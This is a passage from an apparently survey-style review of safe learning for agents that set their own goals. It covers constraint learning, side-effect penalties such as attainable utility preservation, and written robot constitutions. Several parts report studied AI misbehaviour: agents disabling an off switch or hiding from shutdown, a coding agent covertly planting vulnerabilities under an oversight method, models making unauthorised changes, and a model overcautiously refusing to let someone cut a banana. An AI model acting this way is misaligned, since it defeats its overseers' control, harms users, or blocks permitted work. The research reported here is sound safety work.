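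Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars that drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushes them off course. The more agile car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million points. The constraint learned from each car's demonstrations resembled that car's tube, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse. The agile car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile robots, which may be why researchers assumed they were recovering the obstacle.

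This matters when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. Suppose one car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, like the earlier car on the wet road, and a better car needs only 25. If the better car learns from the weaker car's driver, it will also stay 50 metres from a wall at that speed, which is safe but too cautious.

If the better car is the demonstrator, the weaker one learns a 25-metre rule. A shield that checks this rule only one step ahead makes the weaker car brake too late. But if the car trains to obey the rule throughout the episode, it learns to start braking at 50 metres, because if it starts any later it will eventually break the rule. Qadri and colleagues' own argument suggests that learning from a more capable demonstrator does not cause excess caution. If the demonstrator can do everything the learner can, a learner that never fails also never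 enters the demonstrator's tube, so forbidding the tube does not restrict that learner further. They nevertheless expect excess caution in this case too, unless the demonstrator is agile enough for its tube to equal the failure set.

To reduce excess caution, they suggest that future work learn a constraint from each of several demonstrators with different dynamics and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two cars at 20 metres per second, this puts the limit 25 metres from the wall, and even more agile demonstrators would bring it closer. When the dynamics stay the same, learning the tube is useful because a shield needs it and computing it is hard. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inverse constraint learning in this way to train a safety filter.

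### Separating the task from the rest

Kim and colleagues' method requires the reward for each demonstrated task. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) requires only a list of task-relevant features, such as the distance to the goal. The method first infers a total reward that explains the expert's behaviour. It then finds the reward, built from the listed features alone, whose policy comes closest to the expert's, and subtracts that reward from the total. The remainder is the constraint, which can be combined with the reward for a new task.

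In the main test, a simulated robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. In 6,000 new situations with three types of object, it succeeded up to 89.1 per cent of the time. With the two unfamiliar objects, its success rate was up to 72 per cent higher than that of the next best method. It also had the lowest violation rates when a robot had to follow new walls at a set distance or wipe new surfaces with enough force. In a separate test, the remainder was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, whereas the constraints learned by other methods still contained much of the task.

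Jang and colleagues then used a real robot arm, which after 16 demonstrations with a bar also learned to carry a T-shaped object without tilting it far. The new object moves differently, but the constraint still worked, probably because it depended on tilt, which the camera could measure for both shapes. This fits Qadri and colleagues' suggestion that constraints might transfer better if they depended on features chosen to be independent of the dynamics.

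The constraint carried over, but learning was still not safe. Training on the real arm took about two hours, and a motorised mechanism put the object back on the tray whenever it fell. The method also depends on the engineer's list of features, because anything the features can't explain becomes part of the constraint. For example, if the expert always keeps to the left out of habit, the robot may learn that the right side is forbidden.

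### Labels instead of demonstrations

People can also teach a constraint by judging what the robot does. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), an evaluator watches stretches of behaviour and labels each one unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe moment. A network then learns which states are unsafe. The evaluator has to see some unsafe behaviour, whereas methods based on demonstrations don't require any. For example, the method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimmer without any unsafe data.

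Labels have an advantage when the dynamics change, since they can mark the harm itself. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with a simple robot called Point and reused it, without further feedback, to train a four-legged robot called Doggo. They left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost function so that it would work for both robots. When Doggo had to reach goals among obstacles, its average cost was 37.3 with the learned function and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. Its return was lower, at 1.20 instead of 1.45. With only three runs each, these differences could be noise, but the learned function clearly remained useful for Doggo.

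In that task, the evaluator labelled every step separately. If it labelled whole episodes instead, what the network learns would probably depend partly on the dynamics again. A state from which a crash is inevitable appears only in episodes labelled "unsafe", so the network will treat it as unsafe too. The labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true cost function, and people would make more mistakes.

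### Exploring before there is a reward

In *reward-free exploration*, an agent learns how its environment works without receiving any reward, then plans for whatever reward it is later given. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a limit on cost. The designer supplies the cost function and a *baseline policy* whose cost is below the limit by a known margin.

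The SWEET method estimates the dynamics from experience and bounds the error in its predictions. It runs only the baseline policy until the estimate is good enough. It then considers every policy whose predicted cost plus possible error is within the limit, and runs the one with the largest possible error, repeating this until the remaining error is small. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of exploration. In the planning phase, SWEET can find a nearly optimal safe policy for any reward, and even for a new cost function and threshold, without exploring again.

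The agent can learn about policies that are too dangerous to follow in every episode by mixing them with the baseline policy. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of a fall, the baseline falls in 1 per cent of episodes, and a reckless policy always falls. The agent can follow the reckless policy in about one episode out of 25 and still meet the limit, but it falls in each of the episodes it uses to learn about that policy.

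The claim that safety adds almost nothing to the number of episodes may not hold when the limit is strict. As the numbers of states, actions and steps increase, or as the designer demands more precision, the bound grows at the same rate as without a constraint. But it also contains the factor 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. If the limit is 0.05 and the lowest achievable cost is 0.01, this factor is 625. If the agent later has to meet a new constraint with an equally small gap, the main term grows by another factor of 625. These are upper bounds, so the true increase may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large one.

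SWEET suits an agent that invents goals in a fixed environment, because it needs no information about the goals, but new dynamics would invalidate its estimate. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *behaviour foundation models*, which have the same restriction. After reward-free training on one dynamical system, such a model produces a near-optimal policy for any reward with little or no extra computation. It does this by learning how often each policy will visit each part of the state space, with later visits counting less. In principle, the same predictions could show how much time a policy will spend in a forbidden region, but they no longer hold if the dynamics change, for example when the floor becomes slippery.

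### A guide that takes over

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) transfer safe behaviour as a policy. They first train a *guide* in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives costs and a bonus for moving around, but no task reward. Once the real task is known, a *student* learns it under the guide's protection.

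The protection has two parts. At the start of each episode the student is in control, but as soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also has an incentive to imitate the guide. Its reward at each step is

r + β log g(a|s)

where g(a|s) is the probability that the guide would choose the same action. An action that the guide chooses half the time loses 0.7β, and one that it chooses once in a hundred times loses 4.6β. The weight β rises while the student is unsafe and falls as it becomes safer, so a safe student is free to concentrate on the task.

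Yang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds where a robot drives to a goal past hazards and, in two of them, fragile vases. In the hardest, every object moved to a random place before each episode. Only their method and one that needed an expert for the actual task were safe throughout training. Agents that adapted a pretrained policy to the new reward broke the limit. Gradually replacing the guide with the student, instead of switching after the first cost, was unsafe in the two harder worlds. By the end, the student could work without the guide.

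One guide can train any number of students, so an autotelic agent could in principle start a new student for each new goal. The guarantee requires the same actions to have the same expected costs in training and in use, which rules out most changes in dynamics. Yang and colleagues warn that the guide may not help if the cost function or the distribution of trajectories changes. New goals can change the trajectories. A student trying to set a speed record may hand over control at a speed the guide never encountered in training, when a crash is already inevitable. Since the guide steps in only after the first cost, the method suits a limit on total cost per episode, but not harms that must never happen.

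### Skills learned without a task

An agent can learn a range of behaviours before it has a task, rather than one cautious guide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) uses this approach, called *unsupervised skill discovery*, to collect data for later safe learning. The later learner needs examples of reaching the goal and of breaking the constraint, which engineers usually produce with hand-written controllers. In the paper, an agent learned four distinct skills in a simple world where a point moves around a block. Quessy and colleagues ran these skills and sorted the results into 100 successes and 100 violations.

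The later learner took longer to find a good policy with this data than with data from a hand-written controller, but after 50 episodes it recognised a larger region as safe because the data was more varied. The skills were not fully independent of the task, since the researchers had to reward them for reaching the goal and penalise them for touching the block to make them useful. Training with 16 or 64 skills took too long to give useful results, which is discouraging for a learner that is supposed to keep adding skills.

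*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that discovered ways of walking during five hours of real-world practice. The paper defines a skill by the average of certain features over time. If the features record which feet touch the ground, for example, a skill in which the left feet do so 80 per cent of the time and the right feet 30 per cent is probably a limp. The robot stores 4,096 sets of features and samples its next target skill from near them. It adds only features that it observed in safe states, and every skill must keep its expected total cost at zero or below. The cost function therefore affects both which goals the robot sets itself and how it pursues them.

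An engineer still has to define the safe states by hand, in this case as an upright posture. The engineer's cost function can be zero or negative in those states. If it is negative, enough time upright can cancel out a fall, so the agent can fall and still meet the limit.

The stored skills also helped when the dynamics changed. After the researchers disabled some of its leg joints, the robot could search its collection for a gait that still worked, and it earned a higher return than the other methods in three out of five types of damage. A gait that keeps an intact robot upright may tip over a damaged one, so the safety limit would need checking again for each type of damage.

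### Objects that nobody demonstrated

All these methods struggle most with new kinds of object. A learned cost function will give some number for a glass vase, but the number means little if no demonstration or label involved anything similar. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two constraints cannot be told apart from demonstrations if they differ only in states the experts never visit. Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a learner treat all undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe and only combine trajectories that experts have shown. That would protect the vase, but it would also rule out most of what an open-ended learner is meant to discover.

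Exploring in advance doesn't help much with new kinds of objects either. SWEET assumes a fixed set of states, which new kinds of objects add to. Yang and colleagues' guide can work in a world with extra information, such as the position of a goal, because it ignores any information it wasn't trained on, but that means it would also ignore the position of a vase if that information was new.

A robot could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. It works on a simulated quadcopter and a real arm with seven joints. Chirra and colleagues' method requests labels only when a trajectory contains enough states that the evaluator hasn't judged before. In one comparison it made about 1,950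 requests, which became rarer as the robot did fewer new things. An open-ended learner would keep doing new things, so the evaluator would have to keep answering for as long as the learner ran. The robot must also be able to tell that something is new. If its sensors register a glass vase and a cardboard box only as obstacles at a certain distance, a robot familiar with the box won't recognize the vase as new.

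## Limiting side effects whatever the goal

Several methods predict how an action would change what an agent could do afterwards, and penalise the agent for that change. Nobody has to list vases, lamps and every other breakable object in advance, as they would to define the failure set for a shield. For example, a robot that can't tell a glass vase from a cardboard box may still be able to predict that, after a collision, it could no longer put flowers in the thing it hit.

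Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide every such penalty into two choices. The *baseline* is the state with which the method compares the actual state, and the *deviation measure* is a number for how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation and β is a weight.

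### Compared with what?

If side effects are measured against the starting state, the obvious baseline, they include changes that would have happened without the agent. The agent may then prevent those changes, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. The eaten sushi counts as damage under this baseline, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

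With an *inaction baseline*, the method compares the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi either way, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*.

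The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. This baseline can miss delayed harm. For example, a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the agent can no longer make a difference. The method therefore simulates further steps of inaction both after the action and after doing nothing, and compares the results.

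### What an action puts out of reach

A simple deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, counts how much harder it has become to reach every other state:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x))

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. In a deterministic world, R(s, x) is γ^N if the agent needs N steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can't get there. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could never restore the starting state whichever way it pushed, but pushing the box into a corner put many more states out of reach than pushing it sideways. The agent pushed the box sideways with relative reachability, but took the quicker option of pushing it into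 the corner with the simpler measure.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with *auxiliary goals*, which are reward functions that the agent evaluates but doesn't pursue. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the method, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this form:

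penalty(s, a) = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary goals, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on goal i if it started with action a. Suppose the best returns on three goals are 10 each after inaction, and 10, 4 and 13 after some action. The changes are 0, 6 and 3, so the penalty is their average, 3. With a weight of 0.5, the action reduces the agent's reward by 1.5.

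A measure that counted only losses would give 2. The 2019 paper also counts gains, so that the agent is penalized for avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, hiding from that person only increases what the agent can achieve, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

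Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about side effects, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their method adds a bonus to the reward. In a deterministic world it is

β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability of future task i. Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that task's goal from its current state, and Nᵢ′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing since the start. D is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ before that. If inaction would have made a goal unreachable, that goal's term is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to rescue the sushi. The paper proves that in a deterministic world no policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing, so the bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere.

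In small grid worlds, the exact method avoided both side effects and interference, but it ran out of memory in the largest world. A neural network approximation could handle that world but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the bonus.

### Side effects in generated levels

These grid worlds were tiny and made by hand. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a benchmark with computer-generated levels. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours and dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, which break easily. The side-effect score measures how much the positions of green cells at the end of an episode differ from where they would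 have been without the agent. The benchmark has 100 fixed test levels of each type. Agents trained only to earn points tended to cause large side effects.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on SafeLife in 2020. They generated levels in sets of eight, usually four sets for each of four tasks, and trained agents for five or six million steps. There was a single auxiliary goal with no obvious meaning. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number served as the auxiliary reward. The comparison was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty:

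| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues evaluated these agents on the levels they had trained on. They also varied the number of training levels in the easiest building task, including one condition with a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though AUP's worst setting still beat PPO each time. The condition with a new level for every episode comes closest to an open-ended generator, but all of its levels contained the same few kinds of cell. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers.

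### Newer versions

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, averaged over value functions that the agent imagines, as its 2025 text explains. A larger change comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary value functions with scores from any set of overseers, such as small language models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. The weight λ of the penalty rises and falls like the multiplier in a constrained method, here after every step:

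λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, α is the permitted average, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so cancelling one violation takes 19 harmless steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches α or less even if an adversary chooses the situations. This guarantee is attractive for an agent with a task generator.

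In one text adventure game, with a target of 10 per cent, the agent committed violations in 10.9 per cent of steps, compared with 21.5 per cent without the penalty, and its reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Performance fell more sharply in a software test. A coding agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch for each of 300 bugs, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the thorough one. With a target of 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent of the chosen patches were sabotaged, compared with 55.0 per cent when the system always chose the thorough patch. But the share of bugs fixed fell from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent, barely above the 12.0 per cent that the minimal patches achieved.

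The method now needs a description of harm, because something has to measure ℓ after each action. The proof also assumes that the default action is harmless and that the set of states is finite. The time before the guarantee holds depends on the largest λ that any state requires, so a generator that kept adding worlds requiring a larger λ could postpone the guarantee indefinitely. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

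Side effects remain common in current systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made changes the user had not authorised. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies each action by whether the agent can undo it exactly, compensate for it at a cost, or do neither. Someone has to make this classification for each new tool.

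### The learner's own goals as auxiliary goals

In all the experiments above, the designers gave the agent its task. The conclusions below about agents that set their own goals follow from the formulas, not from experiments, except where a source is named.

An autotelic agent already estimates the value of many goals, which is most of what AUP requires. Turner and colleagues similarly suggested in 2019 that an agent could learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use the value functions from this training as auxiliary goals when it took on a more ambitious task. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) supports the idea with a theorem showing that an agent that will learn its true objective only later should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible ones. An agent that generates its own goals is in a similar position because it doesn't yet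 know which goals it will set later.

Problems arise when the set of goals grows. Suppose the agent adds 27 new goals, all of them ways of running that the action with a penalty of 3 doesn't affect. The changes still add up to 9, but the mean falls from 3 to 0.3, so the same damage now receives a tenth of the penalty. The 2019 version of AUP divides by the total value of the goals after inaction, which dilutes the penalty in the same way. If the designer uses the plain sum instead, the penalty grows with every new goal that an action affects, until the agent's best option may be to do nothing. The designer could also use the largest single change, which is 6 in this example. Adding goals can't reduce it, but a single eccentric goal can give a harmless action a large penalty.

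A new goal also offers little protection at first. Before the agent has learned anything about arranging flowers, it may estimate that goal's value as close to zero whether the vase is whole or broken. It might have to practise with vases, and perhaps break a few, before the goal gives it a reason not to break them.

A designer could avoid these problems by fixing the auxiliary goals and letting only the agent's own set of goals grow. The penalty would keep its meaning, but it might not respond to new kinds of object. As a compromise, the designer could use written rules to screen the agent's goals before they enter the auxiliary set. Relative reachability doesn't need a list of goals, but it gives every state the same weight, so many new, unimportant states in a world also dilute the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would help if people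 kept supplying it.

### Mastering goals and gaining power

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, 2022) describes agents that pursue harder and harder goals until they have mastered every achievable skill. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), by contrast, penalises gains in ability. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Autotelic agents are built to increase something very close to this.

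The conflict is smaller than it looks because AUP compares an action with inaction at the same moment, using the same value functions for both, so it doesn't penalise the agent for getting better with practice. The value after inaction also includes whatever the agent could do next. Suppose a robot arm has ten auxiliary goals, and four of them involve objects it can reach only with a stick. Each of those four is worth 10 with the stick in hand. If the agent knows how to pick the stick up, doing nothing for one step only delays it, so with γ = 0.99 each of the four is still worth 9.9 after inaction. Averaged over all ten goals, the penalty for picking up the stick is 0.04.

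But the agent uses learned estimates. If it has learned to use a stick but not to fetch one, it may value the four goals at 0 after inaction. The penalty for picking up the stick is then 4, which is more than the penalty of 3 for the action that spoiled another goal. AUP would therefore discourage an ability mostly while it was new, which is when an open-ended learner has most to gain from it. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023) describes how autotelic agents use mastered skills to learn further ones, so the penalty could prevent the agent from learning any skills that build on using the stick.

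The comparison with one step of inaction can also be too lenient. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off switch. At the first step, it loses almost nothing by waiting, because it can still disable the switch at the next. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would make it 250 at the discount factor they used. Simulating several steps of inaction corrects this.

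Penalising only losses of ability would let the agent gain abilities freely, but it would also remove the protection against the agent avoiding shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments with the inaction baseline, agents disabled an off switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. Shutdown would stop an agent with thousands of its own goals from pursuing any of them.

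*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures people's ability to reach many possible goals, whereas AUP measures the agent's. A penalty on reducing people's ability would let the robot learn to use any number of sticks, as long as it didn't take them from anyone. However, the agent would need a good model of what people can do and how they behave.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

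All these methods treat inaction as a neutral default. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a self-driving car might then stop steering because that counts as the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues describe a subtler problem on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the car incurs no penalty for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one without referring to the task.

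Another default is an agent that always delegates to a human, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses. This is useful for generated worlds because it doesn't depend on what each world contains, but somebody has to know how to act in every one of them. In Overman and Bayati's software test, four different defaults all kept the rate of sabotage within 1.1 percentage points of the target, but a code repository doesn't get worse while the agent waits. PAIRED's hopper will probably fall if it does nothing, so a penalty relative to inaction would hardly discourage falling.

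### Damage in instalments

If nothing else is changing, an agent gains little by splitting harm into many small steps, because ten small losses add up to about the same penalty as one large loss. Splitting would let the agent easily evade a limit on the penalty at each step, but not a limit on the total.

Delayed harm is harder to deal with. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With a stepwise baseline and simulated inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. This brings back offsetting, which they propose to prevent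 by having the task reward cover every state in which the task remains done.

That remedy doesn't suit an agent that keeps changing its goals, because the reward for a goal ends when the agent moves on. The agent then has a reason to dismantle the tower it built yesterday if the baseline is its first day, but resetting the baseline with each goal makes yesterday's damage count as normal. Suppose each goal earns 1 point and does lasting damage with a penalty of 0.05. Every goal is worth pursuing, and after 1,000 goals the penalties add up to 50.

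### Blocking useful change

A strong penalty can stop the agent from doing anything. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the penalty's weight became large enough. *RLVP* (2026) found that training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and also rewarding the agent for following the rules. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent becomes useful. Overman and Bayati's update rule automates a similar search.

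Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict constraint so that the agent could still make useful changes. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could not make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. But a large enough reward outweighs any penalty, and an agent that writes its own reward functions may also set the size of the rewards.

A designer could instead treat the side-effect measure as the cost function in a CMDP, with a threshold on the total cost over the agent's lifetime. Larger rewards would then no longer justify larger side effects, and neither the cost function nor the threshold would depend on the current goal. The agent could still cause some side effects, but if every new goal required a little irreversible change, it would eventually reach the threshold and have to stop.

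## Written rules for the goals an agent proposes

A designer can restrict the goals an agent proposes, as well as applying a cost limit or a penalty to its actions. Someone who reads the goal "put the phone in the bowl of water" can reject it without knowing how the robot moves its arm or what its other goals are.

Usually, a language model receives a description of the surroundings and proposes goals. A screening step, often another call to a language model, checks each goal against a list of written rules and rejects any that break them. A policy then attempts one of the remaining goals. A designer can also add a shield, which checks each action. The rules are a task-independent constraint because they don't refer to the current goal or the environment's parameters. But they work only as well as the screening step can apply them to goals that nobody foresaw.

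### Robots that chose their own tasks

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) let a language model invent tasks for real robots. Over seven months, their team at Google DeepMind used 53 robots in four office buildings, running more than 20 at once at the peak. The robots recorded about 77,000 episodes with over 6,650 different instructions. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier system had let robots under a language model's control drive around real buildings and propose their own goals.

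Each robot drives to a place with objects, where a model that can interpret images describes the scene and lists five objects. A language model receives this text together with the rules and proposes up to ten tasks. A language model then screens the tasks, using the same rules and a summary of the three ways to carry out a task: a scripted routine for picking things up, a learned policy called RT-2, or a person operating the robot remotely. For each task, the model either names one of the three or gives a reason for rejecting it. The system then picks at random from the accepted tasks.

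Ahn and colleagues call the rules a *robot constitution*. They fall into four groups:

- Three general laws, adapted from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The robot may not injure a human, must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first law, and must obey orders unless that conflicts with either.
- Safety rules against tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects.
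- Rules about the robot's body. It may not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms.
- An optional instruction from a person, such as to collect gardening tasks.

Asimov's laws put obedience before self-protection. Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people were more likely to request something that endangered the robot than the other way round.

A knife is the only example in the rule about sharp objects. When the proposer suggested cutting paper with scissors, the screening model rejected the task under that rule, whereas a screening model without the rules assigned it to a human operator. A list of forbidden objects would have needed an entry for scissors. A rule in words can cover goals that nobody listed because the language model uses general knowledge about the world to apply it.

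But the goal has to be in words too. Many autotelic agents represent goals as coordinates or images, and a description such as "move the hand to this point" may leave out the cup there. The reward programs in Habitats are a middle case. A screening model could reject a program that rewards hard landings, but a program that rewards speed doesn't show how the policy will learn to move.

### What the screening let through

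To measure how well the screening worked in ordinary conditions, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the system proposed in 64 scenes. They judged 31 of them (12 per cent) unsafe or impossible for the robot. The screening rejected 17 of these, so 14 of the 214 accepted tasks (7 per cent) were unsuitable. It also rejected 28 suitable tasks.

All 14 misses occurred when the system proposed tasks for a human operator. The prompt in this setting called for complex and creative tasks instead of simple picking and placing, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the misses to this demand for diversity. The operators refused to carry out the missed tasks.

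A second test used five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. The researchers varied whether the proposer and the screening model received the rules. The shares of unsuitable tasks that remained were:

| Proposer's prompt | No screening | Screening without rules | Screening with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for dangerous tasks | 73% | 74% | 13% |
| No rules | 82% | 85% | 43% |
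| Rules | 30% | 33% | 17% |

Giving the rules to both models reduced the share of unsuitable tasks from 85 to 17 per cent. The samples are small, with 14 to 50 tasks per cell, and some of the unsuitable tasks were merely impossible. Screening without rules had almost no effect, so having a language model check the tasks isn't enough by itself.

Ahn and colleagues used physical safeguards and human supervision alongside the constitution. The robots had to stay within a fixed area and stopped if the force on a joint exceeded a threshold. Staff removed dangerous objects, and each robot had an emergency stop button. At least one person had to keep every robot in sight unless the area was barricaded. One person watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

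The scripted picking routine also accounted for about 95 per cent of the episodes, so even a badly chosen task usually led only to an attempted grasp. The fleet's record therefore provides little evidence about how safe the constitution would be without these limits or with more capable robots.

### Judging unfamiliar cases

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a larger test of such judgements. For part of it, the researchers took ordinary photographs from robots, used one model to suggest a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and used another to edit the hazard into the picture. A model then wrote harmful and harmless instructions for the scene, and a rule against the harmful ones. Other cases came from US hospital reports of injuries. People labelled instructions as desirable or undesirable,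 and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each one violated a given constitution.

Without a constitution, the model agreed with people in 83.6 per cent of cases, so most of its accuracy evidently came from its own common sense. Agreement rose to 85.1 per cent with Asimov's three laws and to 87.7 per cent with a generated constitution of 128 rules, about 300,000 characters long. These small gains may partly reflect the wording of the question, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider more ambiguous.

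The rules made far more difference when the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution. With that hostile prompt, agreement was 33.6 per cent without a constitution and 80.9 per cent with the long one. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" doesn't depend on the model's idea of good, so a flawed or manipulated model can still apply it. A short rule about doing what a good person would do worked very well with the normal prompt but much less well with the hostile one.

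Some evidence also suggests that such rules carry over to new kinds of cases. The generated rules came from the altered photographs, but the best set also raised agreement on the hospital cases from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent. In a live demonstration, however, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

Applying a rule to a picture is much harder for models than applying it to text. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models an image of several objects and a written limit, such as a maximum weight of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of the 164 tasks. Yet the three best models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time. Many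 of the errors were about what a particular gripper could hold, which a model can't work out just from knowing that heavy or awkward objects are dangerous. A robotics model trained further on just 200 examples had a lower violation rate than any of the major models.

Those models are now more than a year old. Google DeepMind has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). It tests whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe operations, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is appropriate when the rules don't clearly cover a goal.

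Newer models still make dangerous choices when they control robots. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested six of them on a benchmark called RoboRisk, first without written rules and then with a safety system. The system gives 13 rules to the planning model and to three checks, or *gates*. The first gate judges the goal, the second judges each proposed action, and the third judges steps that may be irreversible, such as pouring or opening the gripper. The shares of runs with actual or likely harm were:

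| Model | Setting | Without rules or gates | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical robot | 23.1% | 0% |
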